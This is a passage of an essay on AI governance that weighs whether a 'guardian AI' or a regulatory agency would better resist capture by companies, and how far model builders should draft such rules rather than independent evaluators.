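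Companies also corrected each other in public. Google, Meta and IBM opposed OpenAI's licensing plan in 2023, and Kaplan answered Pachocki within two weeks, using evidence from models his own company had trained. A guardian with one builder would have no equivalent critic. If all the leading companies built it together, its rules might be better, but few people with comparable knowledge would be left outside the project to find its mistakes.

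A guardian could be better than an agency in that, once it was running, companies couldn't hire away its staff, fund the think tanks it relied on or call the president before it acted. Companies can influence an agency for decades, but they would have to exert most of their influence on a guardian while people were writing its rules. That would help if the drafting were open and careful, but if one company did it in private, an error or an exemption that favoured the company could last as long as the guardian did.

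### Whether builders should write the rules

The best argument for letting builders draft the rules is that outsiders would get them wrong. Outside estimates of the computing power behind Claude were much too high, so a regulator who relied on them might have set a threshold too high to cover the intended models. Only developers had the loss figures, and no academic could have reported Anthropic's experience with faulty training environments. A guardian AI would be far more complicated than a licence, so drafting its rules without such knowledge would do even more damage.

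This shows that builders must take part, but not that they should make the final decisions. Outsiders also see some problems early. In January, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. Caputo, an Oxford researcher who had no model to sell, raised a concern close to Kaplan's main objection nearly two years before Kaplan did.

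With a licence or a capability limit, supplying evidence is fairly easy to separate from making the decision. An independent body could keep a secret set of test documents, run every company's models on it and set the limit, while Pachocki and Kaplan argued in public about what the results meant. That separation is harder with a guardian AI. Even if a legislature wrote the list of threats, engineers would have to turn words like "catastrophe" into something a machine could act on, and in doing so they would settle many of the hard cases. Independent evaluators could test the result before anyone switched it on, but they would need the power to refuse approval. In June 2026, OpenAI asked Congress not to give the government that power over its models.
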